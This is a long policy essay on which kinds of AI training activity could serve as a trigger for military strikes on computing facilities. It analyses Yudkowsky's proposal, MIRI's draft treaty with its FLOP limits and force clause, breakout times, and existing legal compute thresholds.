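# Defining which AI training activity would justify a military strike

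## What a trigger for a strike would have to measure

Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that states should stop certain kinds of AI training by agreement and, if all else fails, by a strike. A strike here is a physical military attack on computing facilities or on what supplies them, as distinct from hacking or sanctions. Anyone who proposes this needs a trigger, the condition that would count as grounds for attack once a government judged it met. A trigger becomes a red line when a government communicates it, precisely or loosely, to those it wants to deter. Nuclear inspectors can at least look for enriched uranium. What an inspector or targeting officer should measure in AI training is far less obvious, because training consists of calculations on chips that are also used for many harmless ones.

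Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), brought the idea to a wide public. He expects superhuman AI built by anything like present methods to kill everyone on Earth. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Yudkowsky refused to sign it because he thought it asked for too little, and he published his own proposals in TIME. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. Large clusters of GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, would be shut down, and states would track every GPU sold. States would also cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, and lower the cap over the years as training methods grew more efficient. If intelligence showed that a country outside the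 agreement was building a GPU cluster, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

Yudkowsky's article gives no figures for the size of a "large" run, the starting ceiling or the rate at which it falls. The ceiling limits the computation used in training, whereas the airstrike would be a response to a country building a cluster, which it could do before training anything. Yudkowsky also considered an exception for AIs trained only on biology problems, without text from the internet, and not to the point where they start talking or planning, though he said he would drop it at once if it complicated matters. That exception would depend on the purpose of the training and on what the model could do, which brings the number of different measures to four. He did not claim that the ceiling marked the real danger point, and wrote that the key thresholds may not be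 obvious and that a laboratory could cross a critical one without noticing.

Yudkowsky clarified two days later, in a note included in a repost of the TIME text, that he was not calling for nuclear strikes, as many readers had thought, and that the taboo on first use of nuclear weapons still made sense to him. He meant that the allies should be ready to destroy the site by conventional means even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He conceded that most treaties bind only their signatories and that declaring an intent to strike a non-signatory is extraordinary, but he cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, as a precedent. He also insisted that countries must state explicitly, in advance, what will make them use force. His own article does not meet that standard, because a government reading it could not tell whether five hundred chips or fifty thousand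 would make it a target.

### Training a model and running it

A current AI model is a long list of numbers, called weights, plus a recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. Models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary from MIRI. Training sets the weights automatically. In pre-training, the developer starts with random weights and gives the model text with the next word hidden. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next words. Software then measures the error, calculates which way to move each weight to reduce it, and adjusts them all slightly. After trillions of words, the model can continue almost any text sensibly.

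Post-training is any further training after that first large run. The developer may show the model examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task such as a maths problem, a grader scores the attempt, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. Inference is running an existing model, for example to answer a question, without changing its weights. Every chatbot reply is inference, but so are the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, which is one reason why inference and training are harder to separate in a working data centre than on paper.

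The usual measure of a training run is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that the chips perform. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a law or treaty requires a report, imposes monitoring or bans the run. A developer, who knows the model, can estimate a run's FLOP with a rule of thumb: six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For each token, producing a prediction takes about two operations per weight, and working out the corrections takes about four more. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Inference takes only about two operations per weight for each token, because there are no corrections to work out.

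Someone outside the laboratory usually knows neither the number of weights nor the amount of text, and has to start from the hardware:

total FLOP = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × time in seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the work achieves. Chips lose a good part of that speed waiting for data from memory or from one another.

An NVIDIA H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations (FLOP) per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Analysts convert other chips into "H100-equivalents" to compare clusters, which are sets of chips connected so that they can work on one task. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of 10,000 H100s performs 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The cluster could do that in a million seconds, or about twelve days.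 At the same utilisation, a thousand chips would need nearly four months, and a hundred thousand would need a little over a day.

An observer abroad would have difficulty estimating every term in the formula. Purchases and electricity use give some idea of the number of chips. Their speed depends on the model of chip and the number format, since an H100 runs about twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit. Utilisation can't be observed from outside, and guessing 20% when the true figure is 50% understates the total by a factor of two and a half. Time is even harder to estimate, because only the hours spent on that particular training run count. Over a year, the 10,000-chip cluster could complete about thirty runs the size of DeepSeek-R1's, or none if it spent the year answering customers' questions.

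### Four things to measure

A trigger could be based on the amount of computation used, the size of the cluster, the type of activity, or the model's tested capability. These can first be known at different times.

| Measure | Before training | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation used | Only as the developer's plan | As a running total, given access to the chips or their logs | Yes, if the logs are complete and honest |
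| Cluster size | Yes, from construction, power supply and chip purchases | Yes | Yes |
| Type of activity | Only as an intention | Yes, for someone who can tell what the chips are doing | From records and witnesses |
| Tested capability | Only as a forecast | In part, by testing unfinished versions | Yes, though it can still rise |

A limit on computation has the advantage of being a number, but a training run crosses it only partway through, and until then the run looks the same as the start of a smaller, lawful one. A government that strikes before the limit is crossed is therefore acting on a forecast of what the developer will do. If it waits, it may have very little breakout time, the interval between the start of a violation and the point at which it is too late to stop. The 2025 draft treaty would ban training at 10^24 FLOP, which a cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation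 would reach in about seven hours.

Cluster size is the only one of the four that outsiders can learn well in advance. Scher and colleagues consider verification practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised and frontier development takes thousands of them. *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, sounds much less hopeful. It says that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at human level across most tasks) needs only computing power, electricity and expertise, which dozens of facilities already have, and that it gives off no radiological signature. I don't think these two views really contradict each other.

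The two claims are compatible, because a spy satellite may find every large data centre on Earth and still not reveal what any of them is computing. The same chips are used to "train, enhance, and deploy" models, according to the Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2025). The campaign group ControlAI has a different objection to this kind of measure. Its *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* criticises domestic bans on new data centres, not strikes, but the same reasoning applies to strikes. It argues that companies that want superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would put their money and talent into other ways of pursuing it, so the prohibition should be on developing superintelligence itself.

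A trigger based on activity comes closer to what people fear, but someone has to establish what the activity is. Under the draft treaty, monitors begin by determining whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones, which requires access. A country that has refused to join the treaty will not have given them that access.

Tested capability is the most direct measure of the danger, but it is also the last to become available. David Abecassis, a MIRI researcher and co-author of the draft treaty, notes in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that developers have not been able to predict even how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities. Test results also go out of date quickly, because post-training, and software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, can later extend its abilities in ways its makers did not foresee. By the time a finished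 model can be tested, its weights are a file that the owner can copy to another building, so destroying the first building may achieve little.

### Three conditions for a red line

Abecassis wrote the essay as a critique of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed regime in which rivals threaten to sabotage each other's destabilising AI projects. To judge it he drew up a checklist of seven conditions for successful deterrence, based on established work on the subject. Four of them concern the threat and the party under threat: whether the deterrer has the means and the will, whether the threatened cost outweighs the gains, and whether the other side responds to costs at all. The first three concern the red line, and they apply to any trigger, whoever proposes it:

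1. The unwanted action cannot happen without crossing the line.
2. The deterrer can monitor the line.
3. The deterrer can communicate the line clearly.

MIRI's essay illustrates the framework with Taiwan. The United States is deliberately vague about how it would respond to a Chinese attack, but the implicit red line is the start of a large-scale invasion. China could not carry out such an invasion without crossing that line, and an invasion fleet is hard to hide. Both sides know which act is forbidden, whereas with AI training that is unclear.

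By itself, Yudkowsky's cluster-building trigger would fail the first condition, because a country could train a dangerous model on chips it already had. To close that gap, he also demands that existing large clusters shut down. He would lower the ceiling on cluster size over time because better algorithms let a smaller cluster do the same work. But a cluster that was lawful when built could then become too large without any new construction, and "building" would no longer describe the offence. The proposal does best on the second condition, since large sites take a long time to build and draw a great deal of power. It fails the third as written because it gives no number, although a treaty could supply one.

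Abecassis favours drawing the line early, when advanced chips are made or when they are concentrated in data centres, and accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. An early line gains time and is easier to monitor, but it also covers people who would never have done what it is meant to prevent.

### False alarms and missed violations

A government applying a trigger can make two kinds of error. It raises a false alarm when it judges that a permitted activity has met the trigger, and it misses a violation when it judges that a prohibited activity has not. If a dangerous model is trained entirely within the rules, the trigger is set in the wrong place, even though the government applied it correctly. Such a trigger fails Abecassis's first condition, and better intelligence cannot fix it.

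When violations are rare, even good intelligence produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 200 clusters are large enough to matter, that one of them is running a prohibited training run, and that intelligence services recognise a real violation 95% of the time and wrongly flag a lawful cluster 2% of the time. (These figures are invented, and real services would probably do worse.) The services would flag about four lawful clusters, 2% of 199, and probably the one violator, so about one flagged site in five would be the right target. Demanding stronger evidence before acting reduces false alarms, but it also lets more violations through and uses up breakout time.

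How much evidence to demand depends on how bad a missed violation would be compared with a mistaken strike, and people disagree about that more than about computing. Yudkowsky ranks the missed violation as worse when he says to fear a shooting conflict less than a breach of the moratorium. If one missed violation could end humanity, mistakenly bombing several data centres is tolerable. Someone who thinks that outcome is much less likely, or that a mistaken strike on a nuclear power could itself kill millions, will want far better evidence and may conclude that no obtainable evidence is good enough.

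### What governments have said

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have declared publicly that it would attack a computing site because of the AI training done there. The closest official language comes from Britain. On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), in which Andy Burnham called on nations to rally behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems. He was speaking to a House of Commons committee, and he also warned that AI could soon reach a point where it improves itself without human direction (Self, *Burnham*, 2026). He wants a G20 agreement in 2027 (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). His principle concerns a type of activity, and it includes no measure of when a country has lost or given up control and no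 threat of force.

In Washington, the explicit talk of strikes has come from outside the government. In August 2026 the think tank CNAS published *Superpowers and AGI*, a report by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, on what AGI would mean for rivalry with China. The report recommends that the United States track the inputs to AGI and "key performance thresholds" for frontier systems, and run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Stokes acknowledges that the arrival of AGI may be neither discrete nor observable, which would leave no clear moment for such an intervention. The military option made news, under headlines such as *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026).

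At an online event in early September, Stokes said that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other bodies should start working out what intelligence they would need to decide whether extreme measures were necessary. He discussed measures ranging from diplomacy to physical strikes on Chinese data centres that train or run AGI, and acknowledged that strikes could lead to full-scale war, according to a Taiwanese commentary, 愛傳媒's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026). William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight, called it reckless to risk war between two nuclear powers over data centres that merely might be used for AGI. Both men are addressing the risk of false alarms, but Stokes treats it as a problem for the agencies to work on in advance, while Hartung sees it as a reason to drop the idea.

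The reply from China came from a commentator too. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the *Global Times*, wrote that Beijing should treat an attack on its data centres as a declaration of war and retaliate against American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific, and against targets in the United States. He said he wanted to deter such an attack. His red line is much easier to apply, because both sides would know at once whether a data centre had been bombed.

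The two countries have meanwhile moved towards talks. CNAS notes that their leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further discussion. President Trump has also created a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. Wasinger and Yang (2026), in *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, write that the force has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do, reportedly including how to respond to AI incidents.

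## The 2025 draft treaty that ties military action to computing limits

Yudkowsky's TIME article included a threat of force but no numerical limit on computing. In November 2025, Scher and three colleagues at the institute Yudkowsky co-founded published a draft treaty that includes both. It has fifteen articles, with notes on each. The treaty caps the computation that anyone may use to train an AI, and Article XII authorises member states to use force, as a last resort, against projects that break the rules.

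The draft is an example for negotiators to change, and its authors accept that the political will for it does not exist yet. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary, while people keep using existing AI models. The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. The Council would appoint the Director-General of a Coalition Technical Body, which would register chips, coordinate inspections and keep the technical limits up to date. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions.

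### The limits and the reasons for them

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. It counts any further training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training. Anyone planning a run above 10^22 FLOP has to report it in advance, submit the code, open the training data to the technical body's staff, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no permission. Any set of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility under monitoring, whether or not its owner trains anything.

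Scher and colleagues set the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP slightly below what strong models from 2025 used. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, took about 5 × 10^24. They expected models trained under the ceiling with mid-2025 algorithms to be safe, and they wanted to leave some room for algorithms to improve before a treaty took effect. According to a follow-up post by MIRI on the thresholds, a run of that size would cost around a million dollars, so many companies and some universities could afford one.

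The limit for post-training is lower because of models already in circulation. By mid-2025, developers had used more than 10^24 FLOP each to train between 50 and 100 models, and had released the weights of many of them. Nobody can recall those weights, but the authors think states can at least stop people from changing the models much, and the 10^23 FLOP limit is meant to do that. The limit applies to each post-training run, and the text has no rule on whether several runs on the same model add up. Ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP would each stay under the ban, although each would still need approval.

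The monitoring threshold is set at 10^22 FLOP partly to exempt hobbyists. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach it, and Scher and colleagues regard the models trained at that scale so far as innocuous. The technical body could also test models from the monitored runs above the threshold. If models trained with 10^23 FLOP began to do what had previously taken ten times as much computation, the body would know that algorithms had improved despite the ban on research and could lower the limits.

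The 16-chip limit on unmonitored clusters is a compromise. A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce, since small clusters are difficult to find. MIRI concedes that even 16 "probably isn't reliably monitorable", and that the technical body might still have to cut the limit to eight. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. Reaching the 10^24 training ceiling with 16 H100s would take two years, so the chip limit also helps enforce the training limit.

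None of these numbers marks a known point of danger. MIRI would rather have limited what a model can do, but nobody can tell that reliably before training it, and computation is an uncertain substitute. MIRI explains that developers can use small training runs to predict how far a larger run will reduce a model's error in guessing the next word. But that error doesn't show whether the model could, for example, do AI research. The prediction also holds only while training methods and data quality stay the same, and both are improving quickly. Nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could replace human AI researchers.

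MIRI therefore calls its own limits a gamble. The coalition would be betting that 10^24 FLOP is too little to produce superintelligence with the methods known when the agreement starts, and that later secret research won't make it possible below 10^22 FLOP, where nobody would be monitoring. The post compares this to driving in fog with a cliff somewhere ahead, where the driver should brake because the distance is unknown.

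That is a good argument for a low ceiling on training, but a weaker one for treating the ceiling as a trigger for a strike. A lower ceiling makes it less likely that anyone builds something dangerous without crossing it, which was Abecassis's first condition for a red line. But if the paper's claim about the safety margin is correct, a project that has only just crossed the ceiling is very unlikely to be close to superintelligence, so a strike on it could correctly apply the rule and still destroy something harmless.

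### From a violation to the use of force

Article II defines artificial superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An inspector could hardly test for that, so under the draft, AI development that lacks explicit authorisation and breaks the limits in Article IV "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

Suppose that a company uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP, without permission, to train a model for translating legal documents. The treaty would presume that the company was trying to build superintelligence, and the article sets out no way to rebut this presumption. The same run could be lawful with permission, because the technical body may grant exceptions above the ceiling for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other work that the Director-General considers safe. The two runs would look identical from outside because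 they differ only in authorisation. Members can check among themselves whether a run was authorised, but a non-member could never have obtained authorisation.

The draft treaty is less clear about unreported training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Such a run breaks Article IV, which contains the duty to report as well as the bans, but it breaks "the limits" in Article IV only if a reporting requirement counts as a limit. If it does, the presumption begins at 10^22 FLOP, a hundred times lower than the ceiling.

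The presumption matters because Article XII allows a member state to act when there is "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is conducting, or "imminently intends to conduct", activities aimed at superintelligence that violate certain articles. Under the presumption, a government can meet this standard with evidence of the computation and does not have to prove what the developer was aiming at.

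Besides training, the clause applies to violations of Article V (undeclared clusters), Article VI (chip production and sales outside the monitoring system), Article VII (checks on what the chips are doing) and Article VIII (restricted research). These violations can all occur before a training run has started. The presumption, however, refers only to the limits in Article IV. A government that found 2,000 undeclared chips would still need other evidence that they were meant for superintelligence, unless it argued that there was no other reason to hide that many.

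Research is the hardest of these to fit into a military clause. Article VIII restricts work that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence or undermine verification, including work on better training methods and more efficient chips. It sets no numerical threshold, and the technical body can redraw the categories. Article XII authorises measures against hardware and facilities: cyber sabotage, seizure of clusters, military action to disable or destroy AI hardware, and physical disablement of sites. But a new approach to machine intelligence might involve a few researchers with ordinary computers, as Scher and colleagues note, and would then offer no obvious target for a strike.

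Surprisingly, the list of articles whose violation can justify force omits Article X, which obliges a state to admit inspectors. A state that refused them would break the agreement, but other members would have to treat the refusal as evidence of something else, such as a hidden cluster, to justify force. The paper's own precedents include Operation Desert Fox, in which the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998 after it failed to comply with the United Nations inspection regime.

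Article XI of the draft offers a procedure for resolving disputes before anyone uses force. A member with a concern about another government notifies that government, the Director-General and the Council. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to clarify. Scher and colleagues adapted the procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for clarification, and they think even five may be too long.

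If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the complaining state can ask the Council for a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice. Once the Council calls for one, the host has 24 hours to give access. In the meantime, other members may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. If the Council then finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. It can also recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which are the cyber operations, seizures, military action and physical disablement that Article XII authorises. The Council has no deadline for deciding.

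A challenge inspection also needs consensus, and the draft has no rule that stops a member from voting on its own case. China and the United States, the two states most able to train a dangerous model, could each block an inspection of their own sites. The government that suspected a violation would then have only its own intelligence and whatever the technical body had already collected. The draft expects both countries to keep up independent verification, and it requires the technical body to pass them everything it learns.

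Article XI covers only complaints by one member about another, so states outside the coalition don't get this procedure. The Council may ask a non-member for information, but the non-member has no right to the 36-hour period, the five-day period or a hearing.

Nor does force depend on the Council. Article XII allows "a State Party" to act, so one government can decide alone, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. Scher and colleagues hope that the short deadlines will persuade states to wait for a ruling. They add that no agreement can stop a country from doing what it thinks its security requires. The text combines fixed rules with terms that this government would have to interpret for itself:

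| Subject | Fixed in the text | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 10^24, 10^23 and 10^22 FLOP | Which larger runs are safe enough for an exception |
| Clusters | 16 H100-equivalents | Whether chips in different places work as one cluster |
| Research | The kinds of work that may be restricted | Whether a project would "materially advance" towards superintelligence |
| Grounds for force | The articles whose violation counts | Which evidence is credible, and who is about to break a rule |
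| Steps before force | Examples such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council | Whether the situation is too urgent to try them |
| Conduct of the action | No annexation, permanent occupation or regime change | What is necessary and proportionate, and how far it is practical to spare civilians |
| Public statement | Purpose, targets, conditions for stopping, and a promise to stop | How soon security permits its release |
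| Review | The Council must review every action | When it does so, and what it concludes |

The numerical limits determine whether someone has broken a rule, but nearly everything that bears on whether to attack is in the right-hand column. This is normal for rules on the use of force, and no treaty could list in advance what counts as proportionate. But it makes the treaty's red line much less exact than the figure of 10^24 suggests. A government could learn from the text how much computation was forbidden, but not whether exceeding the limit by half would lead to a letter, sanctions or a missile strike.

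Scher and colleagues state the threat explicitly, though many treaties don't, because they think deterrence is central to the agreement and works better when everyone understands the incentives. Their other reason is that an explicit clause can restrain the states that use it. Members promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as an act of aggression and not to retaliate. The attacker has to stop once the technical work has ceased, the hardware has been surrendered or destroyed, or the attacker itself decides that the threat has passed.

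If the Council finds that an action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can impose the same measures as for any other violation. The draft does not provide for compensating the owner of a data centre destroyed by mistake. A finding against the United States or China would presumably need that country's vote.

### Run times and the treaty's deadlines

The authors calculate how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the limits. They assume that the chips work at 8-bit precision (FP8) and 50% utilisation. An H100 performs roughly 2 × 10^15 operations per second at that precision, so each chip contributes about 10^15 useful operations per second. Reaching the 10^24 ceiling therefore takes about a billion chip-seconds, or 11,691 chip-days on their more exact figures. Dividing that by the number of chips gives the time for any cluster, so 16 chips would take about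 731 days.

The times for 10^22 and 10^24 below come from Scher and colleagues. Those for 10^23 follow from the same assumptions.

| H100s | To 10^22 FLOP (approval needed) | To 10^23 FLOP (post-training ban) | To 10^24 FLOP (training ban) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 731 days |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 11.7 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days |
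| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |

These assumptions are more favourable to the developer than 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, under which 100,000 chips would take about seven hours to reach the limit instead of three. The draft counts each 8-bit operation in full, so a developer who switches to the faster format reaches the limit sooner and is not allowed any extra operations.

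Suppose someone in a member state is secretly using 1,000 H100s, and another member learns of it two days into the run and complains at once. The acknowledgement is due halfway through day four and the clarification at the end of day seven. If the Council agrees to an inspection that same day, the inspectors get in by the end of day eight. The run reaches the ceiling late on day twelve, which leaves less than four days to confirm what the chips are doing, obtain a ruling and try sanctions. The procedure can work in this case, but only if another member learns of the run early and the Council acts without delay throughout.

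With 10,000 chips, the run reaches the ceiling after 28 hours. Even if a complaint arrived as the run began, an acknowledgement would not be due until hour 36. Going straight to an inspection helps only a little, because the host has 24 hours to admit inspectors, and any cluster larger than about 11,700 H100s could reach the ceiling in that time.

At that speed, the exception for "time-sensitive situations" could cover almost every large violation. Article XII requires states to try sanctions, visa bans and similar measures before using force, except in these situations and in emergencies. No sanction works in 28 hours, so for the clusters that matter most, a government could plausibly claim on the first day that it had no time for anything but force.

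Most large clusters would be in declared facilities, where on-site inspectors should notice a forbidden run near its start and might be able to shut down the chips without military force. Abrupt violations would mostly come from a government that had expelled the inspectors, and a dispute procedure would not restrain such a government. The register of clusters would also help an attacker, because it lists the location, type and number of the chips, and the technical body shares it with the United States and China. Scher and colleagues say that one reason to concentrate chips in known places is to make them easier to disable.

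Reaching 10^24 FLOP would not necessarily produce a superintelligence, so the breakout time also depends on the safety margin between that limit and the computation a dangerous model would need. If a dangerous model needed 10^26 FLOP, the 10,000-chip cluster would have to run for 117 days, leaving diplomats nearly four months after it crossed the limit. If the model needed 2 × 10^24 FLOP, they would have 28 hours. The authors admit that nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would need, so any judgement that force is the last resort also depends on an unknown quantity.

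Small clusters have the opposite problem. Sixteen H100s would take two years to reach the training ban's threshold, long enough to run the whole dispute procedure dozens of times, but the coalition would first have to find them, and anyone may own that many without declaring them. The same chips could break the post-training ban in 73 days if the model fits in their memory. Scher and colleagues discuss the two-year figure but not the 73-day one. A strike on so small a target would be absurd in most circumstances, and the treaty relies heavily on the word "proportionate" to rule it out.

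States could lengthen breakout times by dismantling existing chips and the factories that make them. The authors estimate that a country might then take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for superintelligence. They decided against this option because people would lose the use of today's AI, and because they are optimistic that verification, backed by the will to enforce it, can stop a rogue state in time.

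### Objections and replies

Some readers think the limits are too low. One commenter on MIRI's post pointed out that the European Union sets its threshold for high-risk general models at 10^25 FLOP and California sets its threshold for "frontier" models at 10^26, so regulators might reject 10^24 as far outside anything they have considered. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, beginning with GPT-4. The MIRI author who replied welcomed the comparison and said that the post had concentrated on the safety analysis. The laws the commenter cited impose duties on developers who pass the thresholds but let them continue training. The treaty's limit has a different purpose, because exceeding it can lead to an attack. Whether it should therefore be lower or higher depends on whether one is more worried about missing dangerous training or attacking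 harmless training.

Another reader made nearly the opposite complaint, arguing that if superintelligence needed only 10^20 FLOP, about 27 hours on a single H100, no agreement could enforce a limit that low, so a good plan should not depend on enforcing one. The draft does not solve this problem. It restricts research partly to keep the necessary computation from falling so far, but its authors acknowledge that their approach would not be robust if some other kind of AI worked with far fewer chips. A strike would not help either, because the training could take place in any office building.

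The limits are also weaker as a red line because they can change quickly. When delay would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately alter the FLOP thresholds, the size of cluster that states must declare, and the boundaries of restricted research. The change lasts thirty days, after which it needs the Council's approval, and either Council member can veto it. MIRI, in a post about countries outside the agreement, presents this power as a way to keep up with changes in the technology. But a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP could be permitted one day and a violation the next. The draft has no notice period and no rule about informing non-members, so a government outside the coalition might first learn of the new limit when it is accused of breaking it. The problem should be small inside the coalition, because such a run would already have approval and inspectors on site.

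Non-members generally face the harshest terms. Article XII also applies to them, even though they never accepted the limits, and Article I gives only members the right to own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence without supervision. A country that leaves must give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its larger clusters, and it can still face Protective Actions afterwards. A critic can fairly object that these terms amount to two powers making law for everyone else.

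MIRI answers that a single reckless project anywhere would endanger everyone and cancel out the restraint of all the others. It would prefer to persuade outsiders to join by offering them access to the coalition's computing clusters and giving poorer countries technical help. Those who refuse would lose access to advanced chips and face trade restrictions. Anyone credibly moving towards superintelligence, inside the coalition or outside it, would face escalating measures, starting with sanctions, then cyber operations, and finally the seizure or disablement of hardware. The post cites North Korea, which endured heavy sanctions after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the repeated sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme. Neither example is very reassuring, since North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. In a later post MIRI likened the arrangement to a defensive military coalition, which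 may describe the treaty's position towards outsiders more accurately than the language of consent does. The draft bases the right to act on self-defence under the UN Charter, which many lawyers would contest.

The reply is most convincing about the supply of chips. Almost all advanced AI chips depend on a handful of companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. If those countries and China took part, a non-member would struggle to obtain enough hardware for a large training run, so members would seldom need to consider an attack. The argument is least convincing for a country that already has tens of thousands of chips when the agreement begins, and MIRI accepts that it is vital for such countries to join.

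### The book's version and the 2026 texts

A related draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same four numbers: 10^24 FLOP for training, 10^23 for post-training, 10^22 for monitoring and 16 H100-equivalents for a cluster. According to a footnote, 16 is twice the figure that the book calls clearly safe. The November version tightens the cluster rule slightly by also counting memory, so that it covers a set of slower chips with as much memory as 16 H100s.

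The presumption about aims, the 36-hour and five-day deadlines and the clause on force are almost identical in the two texts, but the institutions differ. In the book's version, an International Superintelligence Agency does the monitoring. Its Executive Council has fifteen seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. A majority can order a challenge inspection or find that a strike was unjustified. No country has a veto, so China could not block an inspection of its own site, and the United States could lose a vote about its own air strike. The great powers would therefore have less reason to sign this version, though an accused state would have more reason to trust the council's verdict.

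The two drafts also differ in what would count as a violation. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies lets a developer who reports a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP treat thirty days of silence from the agency as approval, unless the agency asks for more time. The later text, by Scher and colleagues, requires explicit approval from both American and Chinese inspectors before the run can begin. The later text is more lenient on research. The book's draft restricts any improvement in the capability or efficiency of frontier methods and any research into AI beyond machine learning, while the later text restricts only work that would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification. Violating the research article can lead to force under both drafts, so this change makes the trigger for force narrower but also vaguer.

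The limits did not change in 2026. MIRI's May summary repeats all four and describes the military clause as a right to conduct narrow, targeted operations if other methods fail. On 15 July, Scher and colleagues published the main paper in the proceedings of the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. That version keeps the ceiling at 10^24 FLOP, the monitoring line at 10^22 and the cluster limit at 16 H100s, and refers readers to the original appendices for the treaty text.

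The 2025 draft treaty sets its computing limits for an agreement taking effect one to two years after it was written, and the first of those years has now passed. It cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, and says the true rate is probably faster. Even at the threefold rate, a lawful training run just under the ceiling could now produce a model roughly as capable as DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

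## Legal compute thresholds and the effect of more efficient training

No country has adopted the 2025 draft treaty, but lawmakers already use compute thresholds to decide which AI developers must write reports or run tests, though those developers may keep training. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in SB 53, a Californian law on the most advanced AI models. A US executive order of October 2023 also used 10^26, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

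### What crossing the line triggers

The EU Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm to society. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its computers from intruders. The developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users. The draft treaty makes a similar presumption about a developer's aims but provides no procedure for rebutting it.

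The American order mostly required companies to give the government information. They had to report training runs above 10^26 operations, including planned ones, explain how they protected the model weights, and share the results of tests in which experts tried to make the model misbehave. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to publish a document on how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

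Mistakes under such rules do little harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2025 paper defending thresholds, points out that a company wrongly caught by a registration rule does some unnecessary paperwork. It recommends much more care, including a proper weighing of costs and benefits, before a government uses the same threshold to restrict what people may do with a model.

### Compute as a first filter

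Heim and Koessler (2024) make the most detailed case for these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argue that regulators need an inexpensive way to pick out the few models worth examining, and that training computation is the best measure available for this. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and an outsider, such as the cloud company that rents out the chips, can check it without seeing the model's design or data. Cheating is difficult because, with a given method, less computation generally produces a weaker model. Computation also tracks cost. At the rental prices they assumed, 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, so the rules spare most small firms and universities.

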